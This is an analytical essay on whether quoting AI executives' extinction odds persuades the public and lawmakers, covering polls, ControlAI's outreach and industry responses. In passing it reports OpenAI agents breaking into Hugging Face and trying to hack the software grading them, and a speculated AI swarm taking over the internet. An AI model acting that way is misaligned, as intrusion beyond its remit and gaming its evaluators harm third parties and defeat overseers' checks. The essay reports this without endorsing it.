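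Comparing group 7 with group 1 would show whether quoting Musk's odds has any effect. Comparing it with group 5 would show whether he is more persuasive than a scientist who doesn't run an AI company, and comparing it with group 6 would show what the percentage adds to his warning. Musk is unusually divisive, so the researchers should repeat the test with someone else. The extinction statement would work well for this, because Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Hinton all signed the same sentence.

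Such an experiment would need many more people than Wilson's. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs roughly:

n = 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of people who support, say, a pause. If that share is about half and the quotation changes it by five percentage points, n is about 1,570 people per group, or 11,000 across the seven groups. Testing whether a percentage adds more to a quotation from Musk than to one from Hinton would take about twice as many people per group, because that comparison involves four groups, each with its own random error.

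In 2025, researchers ran a survey experiment with 2,142 Americans on AI's environmental impact. Participants received either good or bad news from either a scientist or a journalist, while a control group received no news.

The researchers should measure support for particular policies and whether participants take a real opportunity to act, such as a working link to a petition. They should question participants again later, because the effect in Berinsky's study faded within a week. They should report results for conservatives and liberals separately, given what Engagious found, and ask each participant beforehand whether they think AI companies exaggerate the danger to promote themselves. If the marketing objection matters to the public, Musk's name should help least with the participants who say yes.

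In each group that reads a warning, half the people should see it in a news report and half in an advertisement from an organization that wants a pause. Comparing the two halves would show how much less persuasive the quotation is when a campaigner presents it.

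## Opinion polls and the results campaigns can point to

Pollsters can measure whether the public has become more worried about AI, and campaigners can count the politicians who have signed up. But both sets of numbers might look much the same whether the executives' words or something else persuaded people, because nobody outside the laboratory randomly assigns people to hear Musk's estimate of the odds of annihilation.

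### Fear of extinction since 2023

YouGov has asked the same question about extinction for longer than most pollsters. In April 2023 it asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned, or 46 per cent in total. The total was 37 per cent in March 2025 and 43 per cent that June, in a survey of 1,112 citizens with a margin of error of about four points (YouGov, 2025). Concern was no higher than before, although in those two years Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed the extinction statement and Amodei had given his estimate of 10 to 25 per cent.

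The first figure may be too high because YouGov had just told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Sixty-nine per cent supported the pause. If reading about technology leaders' worries raised both results, that would be some evidence for the own-words argument, but everyone in the poll read the same introduction, so the poll can't show whether it had an effect.

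The next change was mainly among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned had risen from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives had gone from 45 per cent to 44. This fits Engagious's finding that the executives' names impressed liberals more than conservatives. It also fits a simpler explanation, that Donald Trump favours fast AI development and his opponents have moved away from his position.

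Other pollsters have worded the question differently, which matters a great deal. The table compares four polls: a Yahoo poll conducted by YouGov, reported in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026); a survey for The Argument, an online magazine, reported in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026); a Politico poll, reported in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026); and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

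| Poll | Date | Americans surveyed | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First | 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 63% moderate, significant or almost certain |
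| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September 2026 | Adults nationally | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Read from top to bottom, the results suggest that fear halved over the winter and then nearly tripled, which is not believable. Much of the movement comes from differences in the questions. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent could truthfully tell Politico that the risk is moderate, Quinnipiac that she is concerned, and The Argument that extinction is unlikely.

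Some of these opinions are also loosely held. In the Yahoo poll, 63 per cent thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) reports that 61 per cent in the same poll thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence". At least 24 per cent must have called both likely, though the two are hard to reconcile. In The Argument's survey, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. About 25 per cent thought extinction likely but did not name AI, while about 2 per cent thought extinction likely and did.

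News organisations and universities ran most of these surveys, but campaigners have also run their own, for which they choose the questions. For the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults by text message and online panel. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among worries about AI. This finding is easier to believe because it is unwelcome to AI safety campaigners, but it also supports the foundation's approach by suggesting that the cause might need marketers.

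### A pause, a slowdown or safety rules

Support for a pause depends heavily on which alternatives a poll offers. When Politico asked Americans to choose between pausing to reduce the risks and continuing for the benefits, 48 per cent chose to pause and 31 per cent chose to continue. When Quinnipiac gave people four options, only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

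Safety rules are far more popular than either. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that 74 per cent of Americans already thought in March 2026 that the government was doing too little to regulate AI, up from 69 per cent in an earlier poll. PauseAI can fairly claim that most people want restraint, but most have not chosen the halt it is asking for when polls offered a milder option.

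### Do people know of the warnings and believe them?

Reuters and Ipsos came closest to asking whether people knew what the companies had said. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that, in a poll that ended on 20 September 2026, 69 per cent of 1,277 adults said they had followed news of AI companies calling for a slowdown and more oversight. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, and a call for a slowdown is milder than a warning of a 25 per cent chance of disaster. Neither Reuters nor Quinnipiac reports whether people thought the warnings were sincere.

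Quinnipiac found that only 3 per cent of Americans had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 21 per cent had some and 45 per cent had none. Campaigners who call the executives reckless will find many people ready to agree. It is harder to guess whether the same distrust weakens arguments that rely on the executives' own odds of catastrophe.

In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) took Politico's poll as a sign that most Americans were "buying" what AI leaders had told them. The published questions do not support that, because they were about AI, not its leaders. A person can fear extinction after seeing a film or reading about the Hugging Face break-in, without having heard of Dario Amodei.

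A British poll did ask people for their reasons. According to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, the firm Opinium found in September 2026 that almost one in four adults had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity. Priya Minhas of Opinium credited "very high-profile warnings from people working within the AI industry". This comment directly supports the idea that the speakers' jobs mattered, but it is the pollster's explanation, not the respondents'. People are also bad at explaining their own behaviour, and the question suggested the reason to them.

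There is also a dispute about whether the warnings have reduced trust in the companies. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, argues that Amodei's talk of safety makes the whole industry seem unsafe, much as airlines once found that advertising their safety reminded passengers of crashes. Amodei says the public is unhappy because AI has not yet delivered enough of its promised benefits. Gallup (2026) gives Gioino's view only weak support. The share of Americans with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 per cent in 2025 to 27 per cent in 2026, and from 30 to 20 per cent among adults under 30. But the overall share had risen over the previous two years, when the extinction statement was already public, and Gallup asked about businesses in general.

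### Why the autumn of 2026 proves little

Too many things happened at once that autumn for anyone to separate their effects. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and Evan Hubinger backed him, and within days Amodei, Altman and Musk had all supported slowing down. Politico's pollsters began work on 13 September. Any of these events could have frightened people, as could the previous three years of campaigning.

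Public concern about AI had also been growing for other reasons. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a survey in late June, found that Americans had become more concerned about AI over several years and more worried about jobs. Axios notes that people were souring on AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject.

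Polls that asked the same question just before and just after Coxon's resignation could at least show how much opinion changed, but Our World in Data points out that such series are scarce. The Reuters/Ipsos poll includes one, in which the share of people who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September. If both samples had about 1,277 people, a difference of less than roughly four points, such as this one, could easily be due to chance. Quinnipiac also found that the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had barely changed since March. Neither question mentions extinction, so fear of it may have risen sharply while general opinion hardly moved.

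Even if the warnings shifted public opinion, campaigners would have trouble claiming the credit, because most people probably saw the warnings in the news. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, while ControlAI's two best-known paid videos had together drawn about 3.4 million, according to figures in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The platforms count views differently, but the gap is about thirtyfold. Coxon and Hubinger were also employees, not company heads.

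Campaigners can plausibly reply that they had spent years making the subject respectable, so reporters knew how to cover Hubinger's post when it appeared. Axios, for example, put his figure beside the odds that Musk and Amodei had already given, which is the own-words argument with no campaigner involved. But nobody can tell from an opinion poll how much the campaigners did to make the subject respectable.

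Results from different countries offer a rough check on whether campaigning affects opinion. Public First asked Politico's questions in six countries, with more than 2,000 people in each, according to irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report. Support for a pause ranged only from 45 to 51 per cent. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report, puts Britain at the top and Germany at the bottom. Britain's position is only weak evidence that ControlAI's campaign there, its longest, has raised support. Nearly two-thirds of people saw at least a moderate risk to humanity in both Britain and France, although ControlAI has worked mainly in Britain, Canada, the United States and Germany. PauseAI does have a French branch, so France has not been free of campaigning.

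### ControlAI's supporters in Parliament

ControlAI has the most measurable result of any group that quotes the executives. It began approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024 with no contacts. A year later, more than 100 had signed its campaign statement, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The later figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026), whose two writers disclose that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI and was partly founded by ControlAI staff.

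About three staff members recruited politicians, mostly by writing to ones they had never met and then briefing them individually. Of those who did not support the campaign before their meeting, about 48.5 per cent signed. If each of the 160 or so meetings had been with one such politician, that rate would account for about 78 signatures, so many supporters probably signed without being persuaded by a briefing. Politicians who agree to discuss extinction with a stranger are also likely to be more open to the idea than those who ignore the email.

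ControlAI's subscribers in Britain sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which brought in an estimated five to ten supporters. Talking to politicians worked far better than having the public write to them.

lgonza compares the campaign with eight others and ranks it at or near the top for speed. Its average was about 94 supporters a year, against about 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign. The comparison is less flattering if only members of the House of Commons count. ControlAI had roughly 47 of them after sixteen months, while the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on Europe, signed up 87 in about twelve. The People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman and a popular cause, whereas few politicians had heard of superintelligence. ControlAI's recruitment has also slowed, from about eight a month in its first year to about five a month between December and May, although by then it was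 expanding in Canada and Germany.

The statement that all 125 politicians signed mentions the executives in its first sentence, which reports that "Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists, and CEOs of leading AI companies" have called the risk of extinction a global priority. The signatories then state that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and ask for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. lgonza describes this as recognising the risk of extinction, but a politician could agree with every sentence and still think extinction far-fetched, since the first sentence only reports what other people have said. The statement also does not call for the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants.

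Supporters rarely mention executives when they give their own reasons. ControlAI prints six endorsements on its campaign site, and only one refers to what company leaders believe. That one is from Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI for four years and so did not need to learn this from the campaign. The endorsement from Lord Browne, a former defence secretary and one of the campaign's leading parliamentary supporters, is about the balance of power between states. In a commentary for a defence think tank, Browne (2026) argues for a prohibition on the grounds that no state has an interest in a technology nobody can control. However, City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* quotes the argument that "very senior figures in AI are blowing the whistle", which is closer to the executives' words.

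Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, told The Epoch Times that most lawmakers had still not heard about superintelligence despite repeated warnings by experts, California Insider reports. If he is right, the executives' remarks had little effect on Parliament until someone explained them to lawmakers in person, and the explanation may have mattered more than the executives' names.

### Laws and official statements

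None of this has yet produced a British law. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by May. Sobel also introduced a private member's bill, drafted by ControlAI, against superintelligence, but such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Companies and other supporters of the industry had at least 530 meetings with ministers about AI over roughly the same period, by lgonza's count, and ControlAI had about one. ControlAI had concentrated on backbenchers, who can pressure a government but cannot write its bills.

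In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026), Miotti also credits the group with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. These are real results, but a debate puts a subject on the record without committing anyone to act. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. At a Washington forum in September, he complained that the public had had "virtually no input", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. His complaint is about consent and doesn't depend on any executive's odds. California passed SB 53, but its supporters relied on the companies' promises and the governor's advisers.

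The clearest case of a politician citing the industry's own words is European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's annual speech in September 2026. Digi24 reports her argument that if the people developing the technology were clear, Europe should be too. It says she joined the calls for a pause, while irtafax describes her as backing a more cautious approach and planning talks with the laboratories. She was responding to statements the developers had made days earlier, so campaigners' lists of quotations may not have influenced her.

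### Comparing people reached with people not reached

Campaigns often report how many people saw their message, which is a poor guide to how many believed it. ControlAI sponsored an episode of the science programme SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. Hank Green, the YouTube star behind the show, said in a statement quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

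A better evaluation would compare places that saw an advertisement with similar places that did not, before and after it ran:

effect = (change where the advertisement ran) − (change where it did not)

If support for a pause rose by eight points where the advertisement ran and by six where it didn't, the campaign could credit the advertisement with two points and the news with the other six. No campaign that quotes AI executives appears to have published such a comparison. The Alliance for Secure AI had a good opportunity to make one in 2025, when it showed Musk's "20 percent" to Fox News viewers around Washington and could have polled Fox viewers in another city for comparison.

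Cost may be one reason. To reliably detect a two-point effect by interviewing different people before and after, a pollster would need about 20,000 interviews per round in each of the two groups of places, or about 80,000 in all. Interviewing the same people both times would require far fewer.

ControlAI could test whether quoting the executives sways politicians by choosing at random which briefings include the quotations. With 160 briefings split evenly, the test could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 22 percentage points in the share of politicians who sign.

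## How AI companies and their defenders responded

AI companies have rarely replied to campaigners who quote their executives. Morgan notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not respond to the hunger strikes of September 2025. The three companies on the route of the San Francisco march in March 2026 said nothing publicly either. Silence does a company little harm, and any reply would give campaigners another sentence to quote. Executives have mostly defended themselves in essays and interviews, while politicians, investors and political funds have attacked the people who repeat the warnings.

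### The race defence

The executives mainly argue that if their company stopped, somebody less careful would develop the technology instead. Altman wrote in 2023 that a superintelligence with the wrong aims could do "grievous harm to the world", and that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead could do so too. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* cites this as his argument that America should build the technology first.

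Amodei takes the argument furthest in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay he published in November 2026.

1. Many companies and governments can build powerful AI, so it will arrive whether or not Anthropic takes part.
2. How dangerous it is depends heavily on how carefully they build it.
3. A careful company near the front of the race can make the others more careful.
4. That lowers the danger by more than the company raises it by speeding up the race.
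5. Therefore the world is safer with the company than without it.

Amodei supports the third premise with a story about hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Rivals can also copy safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and carefully built AI can help defend against carelessly built AI.

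If the premises are true, they answer the charge of recklessness well. What matters morally is how much risk an executive adds, whereas his p(doom) is an estimate of the total. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 25 per cent without his company. By speeding up the race, the company multiplies that chance by 1.1, but its good example multiplies it by 0.8:

0.25 × 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.22

Amodei could then truthfully say that AI has a 22 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe while claiming to have cut that chance by three percentage points. But if his company's good example multiplied the chance by only 0.95, the total would rise from 25 to about 26 per cent. With these numbers, the company's example has to reduce the danger by at least 9 per cent to avoid increasing it overall. Nobody has measured either effect, and Amodei has an obvious interest in believing that his company does more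 good than harm.

Dario Amodei's hiring story is also weak evidence. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to mention safety whether or not it drew them there. He adds that Anthropic's rivals are copying its race to superintelligence along with its safety practices.

Campaigners answer the race defence by asking each company to promise to stop if the others do. The London and San Francisco marchers made versions of this demand in early 2026. A company would lose little by making the promise if its rivals refused, because it would never take effect. If they all agreed, they would still need a way to check that everyone had stopped.

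Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. Only the first concerns a race. thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would not, his case depends mainly on the benefits and his confidence that AI can be made safe, rather than on the race.

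That confidence is hard to reconcile with Hubinger's admission that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible, but, as thezvi observes, he does not explain how the company would find this out.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of manufacturing public distrust of AI. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the charge to research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter called AI Panic. Weiss-Blatt calculates that a few donors have spent more than $1 billion to study or reduce existential risk from AI. She links the donors to effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence to do the most good they can.

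Sacks argued that the donors' money had worked by pointing out that 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. But the two countries differ in many other ways, and the comparison doesn't show whether Americans liked AI any better before the donors started spending. The Seismic Foundation found that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI, which suggests that the donors had little success if they were trying to spread fear of extinction.

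Open Philanthropy, the largest donor on Weiss-Blatt's list, replied that AI had enormous potential and also "some unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum agreed. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that "even AI developers think there's a few-percent chance it could cause human extinction", and added that the risk could not be dismissed just because some rich people agreed about it.

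AI developers seem like credible sources on AI's dangers because people who sell AI have no obvious reason to join a plot against it, but Amodei is less independent than he looks. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Anthropic received early investment from Dustin Moskovitz, whose money funds Open Philanthropy, and from Jaan Tallinn, another donor on the list.

A student newspaper at Stanford revived the accusation after the warnings of autumn 2026. Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, alleges "a premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown through a network of political funds, charities and advocacy groups. If that is correct, the network contains fewer independent voices than its membership suggests, but that would not show that its members are wrong about AI.

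### The attack on Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco, but no one was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters later that morning. According to the federal complaint, he was carrying a document that described a plan to kill Altman, referred to humanity's "impending extinction" and seemed to list other AI chief executives. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson.

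In OpenAI's official statement, a spokesperson said there was no place for violence against anyone, "regardless of the AI lab they work at or side of ...", and blamed nobody. Altman pointed to journalists in a blog post that day, mentioning an "incendiary article" about him and writing that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". Mother Jones' *After the attack on Sam Altman's home* (2026) identifies the article as a New Yorker investigation into his business conduct and calls the suggested link to the attack unsubstantiated. In the post, Altman also asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", though he called fear and anxiety about AI "justified".

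Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, blamed people who warn of extinction. "The doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite," he wrote, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). According to NonZero Newsletter, he singled out the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

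Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was vaguer. He told The San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that ideas like these "do have consequences". He said that "doomers" had a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity". Several news outlets took this to mean that doomers had helped cause the attack. Lehane also mocked the opposite extreme, people who promise a future of beachside homes and watercolour painting. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026) presents the remarks as partly a request to the industry, whose leaders had been predicting mass unemployment.

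PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack and denied that Moreno-Gama had ever been a member. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he had joined its public online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting after someone told him it would.

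Criticism of Stop AI is harder to answer because of its co-founder Sam Kirchner. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers told police that he was threatening to murder people at its San Francisco offices. He had disappeared after allegedly assaulting the group's leader, Matthew Hall, during a dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. The group says it removed him that year and has always been nonviolent.

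Weiss-Blatt told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that the lockdown had been a warning sign. She thinks "apocalyptic AI rhetoric" can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, replied that it is easy but wrong to lump groups that want regulation together with people who want to destroy technology by force. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that nonviolent protest gives frightened people "something other than violence to do". Both effects are possible, and there have been too few incidents to tell which is larger.

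Others said the charge applied to the executives themselves. Gizmodo quoted Altman's old remark about the end of the world and concluded, "They were the doomers". In Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, the writer, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, noted that Altman and his fellow chief executives had talked about AI in existential terms for a decade. He found Altman's sudden call for calm hollow.

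The reply is fair as a charge of inconsistency, but it does not show that frightening words are harmless. If Altman's warnings could push someone towards violence, repeating them in advertisements could too. Unlike a general warning, the argument from recklessness accuses named people of knowingly endangering everybody, so campaigners who use it have a particular reason to insist on lawful protest. In this case, however, the Philadelphia Inquirer mentions posts about Yudkowsky and Soares's book on an account in the suspect's name, but no list of executives' quotations.

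### Political money and legal pressure

Parts of the industry have also paid to oppose people who warn about AI through super PACs. These American political funds can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose advocacy arm is Build American AI, is the best-known in this dispute. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes wealthy super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump. These groups call people who work on AI safety "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Sacks has since started his own super PAC.

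Anthropic answered that governing AI well requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, denied that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he thought many advocates were "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt the companies.

OpenAI has also used lawyers and lobbyists. Platformer reports that a sheriff delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of a supporter of California's SB 53, as part of the company's inquiry into whether Musk was directing or influencing non-profits. OpenAI also backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability for serious harm, as long as it published safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally. This is awkward given Altman's statement, in his post after the attack, that the democratic process must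 remain "more powerful than companies".

In a memo to staff that April, Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, wrote that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI, and that OpenAI's "positive message" would win. Dresser, whose job is to sell AI, apparently does not think that talk of doom attracts customers.

### Calls to pace the frontier

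In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. On 12 September, Amodei borrowed the letter's title for *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", even trying to hack the software that was grading them. He thought a more capable swarm with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe.

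He proposed three steps:

- Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

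Anthropic immediately committed to the first of these. The plan falls well short of what PauseAI wants, because Amodei says pacing "does not mean halting model training".

Amodei also explained why he had not supported the slowdown that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023. He argued that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, so studying them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. That is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but he now counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down, and legislators could have used that time in 2023 as well.

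Altman agreed within a day or so. He said pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and promised to let in evaluators too. He also gave up part of the race defence, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Musk posted "Dario is right". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also lists Hassabis as a supporter.

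Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later made a large exception to his agreement, saying that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened while OpenAI was still testing the agents.

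### Trump's "hoax" and other rejections

In a series of posts on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and efforts to limit the technology a "SICK conspiracy". Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* also quotes him asking when anybody had seen an industry's leaders call for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

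Campaigners ask almost the same question as Trump, but they conclude that executives who invite strict regulation must be sincere, while he concluded that something was wrong with the executives. Both assume that strict rules would hurt the companies. Critics who suspect a marketing ploy or an attempt to shut out competitors reject that assumption.

Trump was less absolute the same day when he spoke by telephone to the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* reports that he said "we have to be a little bit careful" but added that he would not stop an industry. Later that month, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended industry-wide steps similar to Amodei's proposal for evaluators.

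Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who has described the risks of AI as overblown, took Trump's side. When the president phoned him during a podcast interview that Monday, the two agreed that there was too much alarm. AI companies would need fewer of Nvidia's chips if they slowed down, so Huang's reassurance deserves at least as much suspicion as Amodei's warning. Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter Capital, complained of "hyperbolic scare tactics" that he thought hid a political agenda.

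Sacks told the companies to "go ahead and pace the frontier" themselves instead of asking the government to step in, and doubted that their motives were "purely altruistic", according to The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as 'hoax'*. Anyone who believes their product might cause a catastrophe can indeed stop making it. Amodei answers that one company slowing down alone would achieve little and that some forms of coordination are legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Sacks's objection is much stronger against a company that has not promised to stop if the others do.

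Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned that hasty regulation would make America lose "the race to China". Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from global AI governance. Amodei had given some grounds for that description by pairing a slowdown with tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China.

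### Did campaigners change the companies?

Michaël Trazzi, who organised the San Francisco marches, has said that executives now seem to be listening. Executives did start to say things that protesters had been saying for years, but outsiders can't tell whether they were listening to the protesters or agreed with them for other reasons.

In their stated reasons, the companies give campaigners little credit. Amodei cites faster progress and the Hugging Face attack, and he mentions the pause movement mainly to say that it was premature. This is only weak evidence that campaigners had no influence, because a chief executive would be reluctant to admit that protesters outside his office had changed his mind. His proposals are better evidence. If the marchers had persuaded him, he would probably have proposed some version of the conditional pause they wanted, but he still rejects a pause. His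 closest proposal is for companies to agree on a common pace.

Outside influence more plausibly came through employees. Workers at AI companies wrote the July letter, and Coxon resigned four days before Amodei's essay appeared. Alberto thinks Coxon had already made the public receptive to Amodei's worries. Campaigners may have helped make it respectable for employees to speak out, but nobody has shown that the letter's signatories got their ideas from a protest or a list of quotations.

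The companies have changed what they do less than what they say. By November Anthropic had begun working with evaluators inside the company. thezvi calls the original commitment excellent but says the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. In his November essay, Amodei also proposed a law that would require audited risk assessments and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following it voluntarily. Outsiders can check whether these promises are kept, but they cannot check his estimate of a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe.

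### Does quoting executives punish candour?

If every frank remark becomes a weapon, sensible executives may stop making them.

1. The public benefits when executives say how dangerous they think AI is.
2. Campaigners use such statements to accuse them of recklessness, which makes candour costly.
3. Executives respond to the cost by saying less.
4. Therefore the public ends up less well informed, and campaigners run out of quotations.

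The third step is a prediction, and the record offers a rough test.

| Speaker | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | 10–20% chance of annihilation within 5 to 10 years (March 2025) | The risk is "not zero" (July 2026) |
| Amodei | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" (September 2025) | A swarm might be able to take over the internet in 6 to 12 months (September 2026); the right choices can make the risks "very small" (November 2026) |
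| Altman | "Lights out for all of us" in the bad case (January 2023) | AI is still the greatest threat (October 2025); competition does not justify recklessness (September 2026) |

Musk fits the prediction best, since the answer he gave The Economist could describe almost any risk. But the real explanation may be his decision to look on the bright side.

Amodei's change is harder to classify. He dropped the percentage but described a specific event with a date attached, which is easier to check than a p(doom). In November he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on what people do. He is right about that, but it does not prevent him from giving a number:

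P(catastrophe) = P(careful) × P(catastrophe, if careful) + P(careless) × P(catastrophe, if careless)

If careful and careless development were equally likely, and carried a 5 per cent and a 45 per cent chance of catastrophe respectively, the overall chance would be 25 per cent, the figure he gave in 2025. Publishing a separate figure for each case would show legislators how much he thinks caution would reduce the risk. Calling the risks "very small" if people make the right choices gives them only a vague version of the lower figure.

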